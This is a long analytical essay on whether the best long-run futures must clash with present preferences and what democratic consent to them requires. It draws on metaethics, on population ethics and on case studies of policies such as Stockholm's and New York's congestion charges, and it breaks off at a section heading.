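# Whether a Better Future Must Differ from What People Want Now, and What Democratic Consent to It Requires

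## The two questions and the terms they need

Recent writers on the long-run future ask what humanity could achieve over centuries or longer if things went very well, and how much better some of the possible outcomes are than others. Several of them think the best of these futures would seem strange to people alive today, and wrong to many of them. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) writes that a successful future would discomfort us "because it is better". In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make the related argument that everyone in a world could approve of it even if it fell far short of what humanity could have had.

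If they are right, two questions follow. Can such a future still be based on the preferences people have now? And can a plan be legitimate when most people would tell a pollster they oppose its outcome? The first question is about what makes a future good and the second is about who may decide, so answering one doesn't answer the other.

### Three claims that pull against each other

The difficulty comes from three claims, each of which is attractive taken alone:

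1. The best futures differ greatly from what most people now want.
2. What is good depends on what people want.
3. A plan for everyone's future needs people's approval.

Yudkowsky's own example shows why all three are appealing. If Benjamin Franklin were brought from the 18th century to the early 21st, Yudkowsky thinks, Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. To extend the example, suppose someone in Franklin's Philadelphia had asked the townspeople to approve a plan to bring about today's society, with its votes for women and its relaxed attitude to sex. Most of them would presumably have said no. Most people today think the outcome better than the Philadelphia of 1750, which is some reason to suspect that our descendants could stand to us as we stand to Franklin. Yet it is hard to say what would make the outcome good if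 it had nothing to do with what anybody wanted. And a planner who went ahead despite the townspeople's objections would, it seems, have wronged them, however well things turned out.

If the good depends on what the townspeople want, it is unclear how a future they do not want can be the best one. If the plan needs their approval, it fails whether or not it is good.

Strictly speaking, the claims do not contradict one another, because each contains an ambiguous word. "Best" can mean just "better than today". "Want" can mean want now, after thinking it over, or after living with the result. "Approval" can mean approval of an outcome or of how people reached it, and it can come early or late. Much of the argument depends on which of these meanings a writer intends.

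### Better than today, and near the best possible

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky, who writes about humanity's long-run prospects, gives the present world without cancer as the simplest case of a better world. Hardly anyone would object to it. Removing other diseases, hunger, violence and racism as well would make the world far better, yet it would still sound familiar. A world in which everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time is at the opposite end of his spectrum, and many people regard it as a nightmare. When he surveyed readers about fictional utopias, single properties such as "no one goes hungry" averaged 4.5 or more on a five-point scale, while no full description of a utopia reached 4.

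A future that is better than today may still be far from the best humanity could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

These percentages need a unit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill get one from gambles. To call eutopia more than twice as good as a given future is to say that an even chance of eutopia or early extinction beats having that future for certain. Put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If a guaranteed future has value $v$, then it is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability $v$ and extinction with probability $1-v$. A future sits at the mostly-great threshold, then, when a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin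 toss between the best feasible future and extinction. (Some reasonable moral views do not allow quantities of value at all, as they concede, but they think a wide variety can be represented this way.)

The scale sets a higher standard than the everyday word "wonderful". In what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. They have a wide choice of cultures, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth has been restored, and there is very little animal suffering. Nearly everyone would call this excellent, but whether it would even be mostly-great is disputed. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own doubts about such futures are not intuitive, since those doubts imply preferring a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of many worlds that seem marvellous.

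Suppose, for illustration, that a future much like the present would score 0.01 and common-sense utopia would score 0.2. Common-sense utopia would then be twenty times as good and would match most of what people say they hope for, but it would still lack four-fifths of the value within reach. So a future can be far better than today while differing little from what people want now. The claim that the best futures clash with what people want concerns the top of the scale, and someone content with a large improvement on the present might never face the conflict.

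### Present preferences and idealised ones

"Different" is also ambiguous. A future may differ from the present world, from the preferences people state, or from what they would want on reflection, and it can differ greatly from one of these but little from another. Common-sense utopia, for example, is very unlike the present but close to what people ask for, while a future in which nothing changed would disappoint almost everybody.

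A person's stated and reflective wishes can clash, as in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. An orphan raised by monks since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of life outside, so he chooses to stay. It seems quite possible that one of the other lives would be better for him, and that he would choose it if he knew what it was like.

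Franklin's fright is the same kind of evidence as the monk's choice. Yudkowsky is describing people dropped into the future "without slow adaptation", and their shock reflects their habits and first reactions, not what they would think after ten years or a careful explanation. Karnofsky similarly observes that much in the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, yet a person who lived through all 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about it. Shock doesn't count in a future's favour either. Yudkowsky warns that only a very few discomforts come from things getting better, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non-sequitur.

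In this report, a preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Preferences are subjective in that they belong to someone, so a person's preference for X over Y differs from the fact (if there is one) that X is better than Y. They are also comparative, so a person who dislikes the sound of some future has not yet expressed a preference about it, because she may dislike every alternative more.

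Economists often infer preferences from choices. That method is little help with the distant future, because people don't choose between civilisations as they do between products in a shop, so we mostly have to ask them. Their answers may also be incomplete, since most people probably don't have a complete ranking of possible futures for the human species. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes several ways in which a ranking can be incomplete. Sometimes a person has a definite ranking that she could discover by thinking harder. Sometimes she could complete her ranking in several different ways, and nothing determines which. And sometimes the options differ so much in kind that she cannot rank them at all; the entry's example is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda.

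An idealised preference is what a person would want under improved conditions. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is what she would prefer after thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" is a related but more ambitious idea. It is what a person or humanity would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. There seems to be no easy way to work out someone's idealised preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. Gaps in her actual preferences make this harder. If nothing in her present outlook settles how she would complete her ranking, two equally careful courses of reflection might leave her wanting different things.

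### Wellbeing and the source of value

The claim that what is good depends on what people want mixes the question of what makes a life go well for the person living it with the question of where value comes from in general.

Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists, also called preference-satisfactionists, hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, though most count only some wants, such as informed ones. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and not simply because they are pleasant or wanted.

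The choice between these accounts hardly matters for most practical purposes today, because money, health and education help people on any of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this agreement depends on our present circumstances and would not hold for a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings. Such a civilisation could fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss without autonomy or growth. A hedonist might consider that future a triumph, while an objective list theorist might think it lacked almost everything of value.

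Desire theories of well-being give only imperfect support to present preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, a desire theorist should say that people benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they actually have. On this view, a future that people would want only if fully informed, or only on reflection, does not benefit them until they come to want it. The entry also includes an older objection, taken from Aristotle, that we desire things because we think they are good, rather than thinking they are good because they will satisfy our desires.

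Aristotle's point and the main dispute in metaethics are both about which of two things explains the other. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true.

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls this "substantive realism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports as the view that correct procedures for answering moral questions exist because there are independent moral truths for those procedures to track. A realist can still treat people's present preferences as fallible evidence of what is good. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson defend welfare economics in a similar way, arguing that preferences are good evidence of welfare even if welfare does not consist in satisfying them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman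 and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that their strategy does not yet fully work. In any case, such evidence is presumably better where people know the options well, and nobody knows the distant future well. For a realist, then, widespread opposition to some future is a reason for doubt, but how strong a reason depends on how well placed the opponents are to judge.

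Subjectivists reverse the explanation and hold that a thing is valuable, relative to a person, because she values it or would value it under suitable conditions. Most add the conditions to allow for mistakes. Someone who wants to eat a mushroom because she mistakes it for a chanterelle is wrong about what is worth wanting, even by her own standards. A realist and a subjectivist might agree that a perfectly informed person would want what is good, but the realist thinks she would want it because it is good, while the subjectivist thinks it is good because she would want it. Subjectivists treat present preferences, usually after idealisation, as the source of value, so people's opposition to a future counts against it unless they would give up that opposition on reflection.

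Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure of reasoning, not facts that exist independently of it. The procedure can overrule anyone's present opinion. How much present preferences contribute depends on the kind of constructivism. Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks that proper reflection leads every rational agent to the same basic moral principles, so people may act on the desires that survive scrutiny and must give up the rest. Sharon Street, following Hume, thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent happens to start with. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who aimed to maximise suffering would have reason to make people suffer. Present values therefore play a larger role in her view than in Korsgaard's, which brings her close to subjectivism.

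### Polls, votes and consent

Prior approval is people's approval of an outcome before it happens. Later approval is approval by people who have lived with the outcome. The two groups would be different people for a plan that takes a century, and the same people, possibly with different values, for a shorter one. In the Philadelphia example, the plan has later approval but not prior approval.

Legitimacy is a separate matter from both. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe it as the question of "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do". Here the word means the moral right of a decision-maker or procedure to settle a matter for others. Social scientists often use it for a belief instead. In Max Weber's sense, a government is legitimate if people have faith in its authority. Having the moral right to decide is distinct from deciding well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia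 of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Philip Pettit thinks a state may impose a just social order and still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. John Rawls, by contrast, held that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust.

Opinion polls, votes and consent can each be taken for "the people's approval", but they are different things. An opinion poll records attitudes at one moment. Answering it takes almost no effort, and the result binds nobody. A vote is a procedure for settling a matter, and it normally binds the losers as well as the winners. Consent is an act by which a particular person gives others permission or authority, and ordinarily nobody else can give it for them.

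A person can combine these in ways that look odd but are consistent. John Locke thought that no one could come under another's political power without his own consent. He also thought that people who consent to form one political body oblige themselves to accept what its majority decides. A citizen of Locke's state might therefore consent to the arrangement, vote against a law, tell a pollster that she detests it, and still be obliged to obey it. Some philosophers also speak of hypothetical consent. Kant, for instance, tested a law by asking whether everyone could have consented to it. Like idealised preference, hypothetical consent concerns what people would say under conditions that may never arise. The contemporary Lockean John Simmons objects that hypothetical consent can at most show that an arrangement is morally justified, and that only actual consent makes it legitimate.

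Attitudes might matter more than this suggests. Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its power over them, although affirming is not the same as consenting. If so, a poll that measured such affirmation would bear directly on legitimacy. But polls about the state and about one of its policies measure different attitudes, as do polls about a plan's procedure and about its outcome.

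Majority approval can also be insufficient. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where anyone who wants to build something must first win a local vote. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but they would probably lose. Masley thinks it would be wrong for the vote to decide the matter, because a good democracy keeps people from imposing their idea of the good life on everyone else. In this example, a majority could block what a minority wants for itself. A plan for everyone's future may also commit a minority to a way of life that only the majority chose.

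## Changes that people opposed beforehand and approved afterwards

The claim that the best futures would look wrong to people alive today gets much of its support from history. People have often fought a change and then, once they or their grandchildren had lived with it, had trouble seeing why anyone had objected. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* moves quickly from the claim that our world would frighten Benjamin Franklin to the claim that a good future would frighten us, so the steps are worth writing out.

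### The inference from Franklin

1. People of the past would have objected to much in the present world.
2. The present is better than the past, partly because of things they would have objected to.
3. We stand to a good future roughly as they stand to us.
4. So a good future would contain things we would object to, and some of them would be part of what made it good.

Yudkowsky mentions that people in the 16th century set cats on fire for entertainment, and that a man in a 1950 film may slap a woman. He expects readers to reply that these examples show only that the past disturbs us. He answers that hindsight hides how much the present would shock people from the past. We see absurd conditions, such as women being unable to vote, giving way to normal ones, but people at the time presumably thought the existing conditions were normal and the changes absurd.

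The claim that the present is better is more exposed, because we are the ones making the judgment.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that a good change is likely to meet objections, not that a change people object to is likely to be good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society could make 1,000 large changes, of which 50 would be improvements, and that people would object to 40 of those 50 and to 900 of the other 950. A good change then has an 80% chance of meeting objections, but only 40 of the 940 changes people object to, about 4%, are good. So Yudkowsky can consistently expect a good future to shock us without treating shock as an argument in a future's favor.

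Yudkowsky also tested the idea on himself. He invented a fictional world by adding every arguably good idea that offended him, including a taboo on discussing science in public, so that people wouldn't spoil the pleasure of discovery for each other. After a while he found the world seductive and began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. He thought that his earlier, more reassuring utopias had perhaps suited people who live in constant danger of death or injury, and would suit less frightened people less well. He may be right, but he may also have just got used to the world by spending time imagining it, and the same doubt applies to the historical cases.

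### Driving on the right

In a non-binding referendum in 1955, about 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left rather than switch to the right, on a turnout of 53%. Parliament approved the switch anyway in 1963, by almost six to one, and the country changed sides on 3 September 1967. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Baldwin, an American transport official who was in Stockholm for the switch, cites a poll from nearly two months later in which 57% of Swedes favoured the change and 20% opposed it. Baldwin adds that this support may be "only acceptance of the inevitable".

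The twelve years between the vote and the poll are another reason for caution, because the case for switching grew stronger in that time. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and officials expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. A Swede could sensibly have voted no in 1955 and welcomed the change in 1967 without any change in values. The poll also came at a favorable time, since fatal accidents were well below the usual rate in the first two months after the switch. According to Popular Science, total road deaths gradually rose again in later years, although deaths per car kept falling.

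Which side of the road people drive on is also a convention. Once everyone drives on the right, switching back would cause a second disruption, so even someone who saw nothing wrong with driving on the left has a reason to be content. The voters of 1955 may have objected mainly to the trouble and cost of switching, and by late 1967 most of that was over. The Franklin argument concerns outcomes that people would object to, and it isn't clear that many Swedes ever objected to driving on the right itself.

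### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm provides better evidence, because researchers asked people nearly the same question six times. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) brings the surveys together. The city's mayor had promised no road tolls before the 2002 election. The Green party then demanded a trial of congestion charges in return for supporting the national government, and got one. Drivers began paying to cross into the inner city in January 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. The authorities suspended the charges before a referendum that September, in which 53% voted to keep them. The charges returned permanently in 2007.

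Among survey respondents with an opinion, 43% would have voted for the charges in 2004 and 34% in 2005, just before the trial. Support was 53% in April 2006, 65% at the end of 2007 and 68% in 2011. By then no political party wanted to abolish the charges. A general shift in European attitudes to tolls doesn't seem to explain the rise, because people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no such charges, still held much the same views as Stockholmers had before the trial.

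The obvious explanation is that people expected the charges to fail, saw them work and changed their minds. Eliasson tested this and found little support for it. People's beliefs about how far the charges reduced congestion became only slightly more favourable in 2006, and by 2010 they had fallen back to about where they were in 2004, while support stayed high. Support also rose sharply among people who held the same belief, and among those who paid most:

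| Group | Lowest support | Peak or 2011 support |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34% | 68% |
| Believed the charges had large benefits | 63% | 90% |
| Believed they had some benefits | 35% | 77% |
| Car owners who often paid | 15% | 53% |

Even among people who said that the charges had no effect at all, support more than tripled.

Eliasson offers several explanations and admits that none is conclusive. Some fears, such as overcrowded trains, did not come true. People also tend to judge an unfamiliar policy by a familiar one, so their view can change depending on whether it reminds them of a tax or of environmental protection. A third explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is the current one. Before the trial, drivers weighed a definite new cost against time they might save. Afterwards, abolition would have meant losing the time they had saved,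 and people usually mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.

Many respondents also seem to have forgotten that they ever felt differently. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charges that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so. This makes it harder to interpret later approval as a sign that people compared life before and after the charges and preferred life after. People who were making fewer car trips had also not noticed most of the drop.

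### New York's toll

Support for New York's congestion charge also fell before the charge began. In a January 2019 Siena College poll, 52% of state residents supported the idea (Streetsblog NYC, *Poll*, 2019). By April 2024, with a $15 toll due to start in June, 25% of the state's voters supported it and 63% opposed it (amNY, 2024). Governor Kathy Hochul paused the plan, then revived it with a $9 toll. In December 2024, a month before the toll began, voters statewide opposed it by 51% to 29%. City voters opposed it by 56% to 32%, according to The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy*.

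Siena College's *Hochul* (2025) found that two months after the toll began, city voters wanted to keep it by 42% to 35%, while voters across the state still wanted to end it by 40% to 33%. The swing since December is hard to interpret because the pollsters changed the question. In December they asked about Hochul's plan to bring the toll back. In March they asked whether it should go, as President Trump wanted, or stay, as Hochul wanted, so some city voters may have been answering a question about Trump. That same month, Quinnipiac University (2025) found city voters opposed to the toll by 54% to 41%. Yet voters in the Quinnipiac poll also disapproved of Trump's move to end it by 49% to 45%, so it seems some of them disliked the toll but also disliked him removing it.

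The statewide trend then stalled. In May 2025, opponents led by only 41% to 39%, which Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) welcomed as a sign of growing support, but in June Siena College (2025) found them ahead by 44% to 37% again. Traffic in the zone fell by 11% in the toll's first year, according to transit authority figures in CBS News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul, NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrate 1 year*, though some drivers told the reporters they still resented paying. Bruce Blakeman, who had promised to scrap the toll, lost the governor's race to Hochul in November 2026. Streetsblog NYC, which campaigns for public transport, treats his defeat as a verdict on congestion pricing in *Election Recap* (2026), but people choose a governor for many reasons.

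The choice of starting point matters a great deal in both cities. Support for congestion charges tends to sink just before they begin, when the details are known and the benefits are not. In Stockholm support rose by 34 percentage points from the 2005 low but by 25 from 2004. In New York, someone who starts from December 2024 sees support rising, and someone who starts from 2019 sees it falling. (Siena's pollster called the 33% of March 2025 the best result congestion pricing had ever had in a Siena poll, so presumably he didn't regard the 2019 question as comparable.)

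### Votes for women and interracial marriage

In February 1959, about 67% of the Swiss men who voted on women's suffrage rejected it. Twelve years later, about 66% approved it. Many men must have changed their minds, because the deaths of older voters cannot account for much of the shift. Even if every man who left the electorate had opposed suffrage and every man who joined had supported it, a third of the electorate would have had to be replaced in those twelve years.

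Swiss men approved women's suffrage in 1971, before women had voted in national elections, so this isn't a case of later approval in the strict sense. But the men could look at the examples of most of Europe, where women could already vote, and of several Swiss cantons, such as Vaud and Geneva, where women could vote on cantonal matters. Experience did not persuade everyone, and the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused women a cantonal vote as late as 1990. The federal court overruled them that year. It would also be wrong to say that "the Swiss" opposed women's suffrage in 1959, because women, who were half the adults and the most affected, could not vote in the referendum.

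In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans, 20% approved, and by 2021, 94% did. Gallup changed the wording of the question during this period, but that could not account for a rise of 90 percentage points.

Stockholm's population was mostly the same before and after its change, but the Americans of 1958 and those of 2021 were mostly different people. The youngest adults of 1958 were in their eighties by 2021. Some of those who disapproved changed their minds, and others died disapproving while their grandchildren grew up with different views. This makes the Gallup series the closest of these cases to Franklin's, since nobody alive in 1750 ever came to approve of the 21st century. Present-day readers will feel most certain that this change was progress, but they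 have no before-and-after verdict from most of the people who objected to it.

### Opponents who were right

In 1989 and 1990 the British government replaced local property taxes with a flat charge on each adult, known as the poll tax. Rich and poor people in the same area usually paid the same amount. The tax was unpopular before it took effect and became more so afterwards. Millions of people refused to pay or fell behind, a protest in London turned into a riot, and public anger helped end Margaret Thatcher's time as prime minister. Her successor's government announced in 1991 that it would abolish the tax, and did so in 1993.

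Tanzania's government moved several million rural people into planned villages in the 1970s. President Julius Nyerere had hoped they would go voluntarily. When too few did, officials made the move compulsory, and in some places they burned houses to stop people going back. The farmers who had resisted knew their land better than the planners did, and the move left farmers far from their fields, on land they did not know. Food production fell, though partly because of drought, and many families left the villages once the pressure eased.

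Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim all introduced road tolls against strong public opposition. Opposition fell afterwards in all three cities, but a majority came to support the tolls only in Bergen.

Putting a policy in place doesn't guarantee that people will come to like it. British taxpayers could see from their bills how the poll tax affected them, and the bills became no more popular over time. Status quo bias may have softened their anger a little, but not nearly enough to save the tax.

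### How often support rises

A few cases on each side can't show how common the pattern is, and the way people collect such cases makes it look more common than it is. Of 100 unpopular proposals, for example, politicians might drop 40 before they start and introduce the other 60. Later governments might repeal 20 of those because people are still angry about them, and 30 of the 40 that survive might become popular. A writer looking for controversial reforms would find the 40 survivors and report that people came to approve of 75% of them. The share is 50% among the 60 reforms that were introduced, and it could be anything from 30% to 70% among all 100 proposals, because nobody knows how people would have felt about the 40 that were dropped.

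The missing cases include New York (in an earlier attempt), Manchester, Copenhagen and Edinburgh, which *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) names as cities that tried and failed to introduce congestion charges. Edinburgh's residents voted before experiencing a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, contrasts that vote with Stockholm's and concludes that people need to see the benefits first. That may be right, but cities that run a trial probably differ from those that don't, perhaps in having worse traffic or better trains, and Edinburgh's voters may have been right to reject a charge in their own city.

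To avoid this bias, researchers would have to list controversial policies when governments propose them and then track opinion on every one, including those later dropped or repealed. Nobody appears to have done this. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) reviews randomised experiments on a related question, whether telling people that a policy works makes them support it.

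The closest thing to a systematic test is work by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm, summarised in the British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025). They began with almost 50,000 answers to European Union surveys from 2005 and 2006 about workplace smoking bans. Opposition was stronger in countries planning a ban for the coming year. In places introducing one at the time, such as Belgium and Scotland, opposition dropped considerably afterwards.

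*Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a research abstract, reports six experiments with 4,629 participants in total. In one, 719 people imagined a 30% tax rise on cars, alcohol or meat. The researchers told some of them that the tax was coming and others that it was already in force. The first group was angrier at the government. In another, 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work. Those who believed the ban was still to come felt more personal loss and thought less about the benefits to society.

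The smoking data cover only one kind of policy, and one that lasted. The experiments measure anger at imaginary policies rather than support for real ones. But unlike the historical cases, they can separate the effect of a policy being in place from the effect of its results. The participants learned nothing about how well the tax or the ban had worked. They differed only in whether they thought it was already in place, and those who thought so were less angry. A bad policy would presumably benefit in the same way. So when opposition to a real policy fades after its introduction, part of the change would probably have happened whether or not the policy was any good.

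### Drift and progress

The main objection to the argument from history is that people in every age approve of their own values. If we judge the past by ours, the changes that produced them are bound to look like improvements, and would have looked that way whatever values they had produced.

In a simple model, a society's values are a point on a line that moves a random step each generation, with no tendency to go either way. If the steps are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between the values of two generations $n$ apart is $n\sigma^2$. If people judge other generations by how close those generations' values are to their own, then looking back they will on average see a steady approach to their own values, which they will call progress. Looking ahead, they would see a steady departure from them. People in every other generation would see the same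 pattern and rank their own generation highest.

Under this model, Franklin would be appalled by us, we would be pleased with the changes since his time, and we would be appalled by our descendants. Yudkowsky starts from these facts, and the model produces them in a world where nothing ever gets better.

The economist Robin Hanson offers a version of this worry that includes a mechanism. He argues that until a few centuries ago, people lived in many separate cultures. Those whose values served them badly tended to shrink, lose wars or copy more successful neighbours, so selection removed bad changes in values. Now most people belong to a few very large cultures, war and famine destroy cultures far less often, and values change faster. Hanson thinks that with so little selection, values drift, and that most of the drift is probably harmful. He points to birth rates below replacement as a symptom.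 People still experience the changes as moral progress because they absorb their values from those around them.

Hanson judges a culture's values by whether they help it survive and grow. A moral realist can reply that this is the wrong standard, since a value might be correct even if the people who hold it have fewer children. But if values spread because prestigious people hold them, then even for a realist, the spread of a value is little evidence that it is true.

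Realists usually reply that values have not changed at random. Many societies that once accepted slavery, judicial torture and the exclusion of women from politics have turned against them, and few have moved back for long. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that this pattern is better explained by people gradually discovering moral truths than by chance. A defender of the drift view can answer that the societies were not independent, since poorer countries copied richer ones, or that growing wealth pushes values in one direction for reasons unrelated to truth. The shared trend would be stronger evidence of moral truth if isolated societies had arrived at the same values separately.

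A more promising reply starts from people's reasons for objecting. Opponents of women's suffrage often claimed that women were unfit to judge public affairs, or that family life would break down if they tried. Opponents of interracial marriage appealed to a false biology of race. These claims can be checked without assuming that present values are right. Where people gave up their opposition because the factual claims behind it proved false, they corrected a mistake by their own standards, and the model of random steps leaves out such corrections.

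This reply works fairly well for suffrage but hardly at all for Stockholm, where support doubled while people's beliefs about the charges barely changed. It is also hard to name a factual error behind every large change since Franklin's day. For example, people in many countries now care less about piety and family honour than their ancestors did, and new information isn't obviously the reason.

### If the objection holds

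If the drift view is right about most changes in values, the second premise loses its support, and so does Yudkowsky's claim that a good future would make us uncomfortable because it is better. We could no longer cite our satisfaction with the modern world as evidence that the changes that would have upset Franklin were improvements.

Drift gives only limited support to people who dislike the sound of some strange future. If it explains why we approve of the changes that produced our values, it also explains why we would disapprove of changes that depart from them. Our values would then have no more authority than Franklin's or our descendants'. A subjectivist could accept this and say that the future would be worse by our values and better by our descendants', with no further fact about who is right. A realist would have to say that nobody's approval is good evidence that a change is an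 improvement, and look for evidence elsewhere.

The prediction that the future would shock us also holds. If values keep changing at anything like the pace of the last three centuries, a future that its inhabitants consider excellent will contain things most people today would object to, whether or not it is excellent. Opinion before a change is a poor guide to opinion after it, as the Stockholm surveys show even over six years and among largely the same people. Most people who opposed the poll tax beforehand did go on opposing it, so earlier opinion has some value as evidence, but a majority against an outcome is weak evidence that the majority would last.

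Whether later approval could justify a change is a separate question, and the drift objection makes it harder to answer. Support can rise because people have learned something, because they have got used to the change, or because other people have taken their place, and repeated polls usually cannot separate these causes. Arguing that a very good future must differ from what people want now, and not merely that it will, requires a reason that does not depend on anyone's approval, before or after the change.

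## How narrow the range of very good futures may be

One possible reason is that very few of the futures open to humanity come close to the best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. A civilisation might then give all its citizens what they want and still miss most of what it could have achieved. The essay compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition's chances depend on how big the island is, how well the crew can navigate, and whether they can send out smaller boats. The essay deals only with the size of the island, which represents how wide the range of near-best futures is.

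They suppose that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to work out what would be best and bring it about. They then ask what share of possible futures, weighted by likelihood, would be mostly-great. They answer that the share is very small, a view they call "no easy eutopia".

### What the scale assumes

The argument relies on the scale described earlier, which runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future and uses gambles between the two to set the values in between. On this scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses 0.5, where mostly-great futures begin.

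Such numbers exist only if the ranking of futures meets four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s for a person's preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply them to how good prospects are, whoever prefers them:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
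- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is better.

Completeness is probably the hardest assumption to accept. Someone who cannot rank the pyramids against the giant panda is unlikely to be able to rank a galaxy of contemplative monks against a galaxy of jazz musicians. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in a footnote that completeness is a very substantive assumption. If many futures are incomparable, "at least half as good as the best" has no clear meaning for them, and there may be no single answer to how narrow the range of very good futures is.

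### How a wonderful world could fall short

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is similar. Farms now keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and that suffering may outweigh most or all of what humans have gained from progress. Someone who rejects that judgement may well hold another view on which the present world fails badly. An opponent of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. On any of these views, a society can have a terrible flaw that most of its members accept.

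Greater wealth might fix many of today's flaws without anyone aiming at a near-best future. A harder test of whether the range of very good futures is narrow is therefore common-sense utopia, the rich and peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people described earlier. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an "easygoing liberal" who cares mainly that people can live the lives they want, and who would call this world at least mostly-great. They list more than a dozen ways this person could be wrong.

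The population of common-sense utopia may be far too small. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each add up to 10 trillion, while 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each add up to 100 trillion. On a critical-level view, only each person's wellbeing above some level counts, and any shortfall below it is subtracted from the total. If that level is 20, the smaller population scores 8 trillion and the larger one minus 100 trillion. Whichever view is right, its inhabitants might never notice a mistake about size, because a larger population would not make any of them better off.

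Its treatment of digital minds could also be wrong. The description rules out nearly all suffering among such beings, but they might still be much worse off than they could have been. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and switching them off might count as killing them. Giving them full rights is also risky, since they could multiply quickly, outvote everyone else and end up running society. That would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

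A mistaken account of wellbeing could lose just as much value. Filling the future with the "happiness machines" mentioned earlier would be a mistake if wellbeing requires more than pleasure, but if only pleasure matters, a future of humans living full lives of friendship and achievement would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. The inhabitants' contentment would not show that the account was right, particularly if they had engineered themselves or their children to be content.

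Dividing up space is another difficulty, because the first settlers to leave the solar system might capture nearly all the resources humanity will ever be able to use. If whoever arrives first may keep what they find, a handful of people could own most of these resources. Equal shares would give a great deal to people who have no use for the resources or would use them badly. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the universe untouched, but anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than bare rock would see that as an enormous loss.

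Finally, the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so before reflecting on them enough, and any mistakes on the other questions would then last. Earlier generations' mistakes about slavery and women's rights did not become permanent, partly because nobody had the power to make them so.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option, meaning one that leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. They do not say which answers are right. This shows only that almost any future will fail by somebody's morality, but to fall short, common-sense utopia must fail by the correct one. If the easygoing liberal is right, most of these supposed mistakes make the future only slightly worse. The list mainly shows how many questions a civilisation might have to get right, and the case for narrowness also needs an account of how much worse each wrong answer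 would make the future.

### Value as a product of factors

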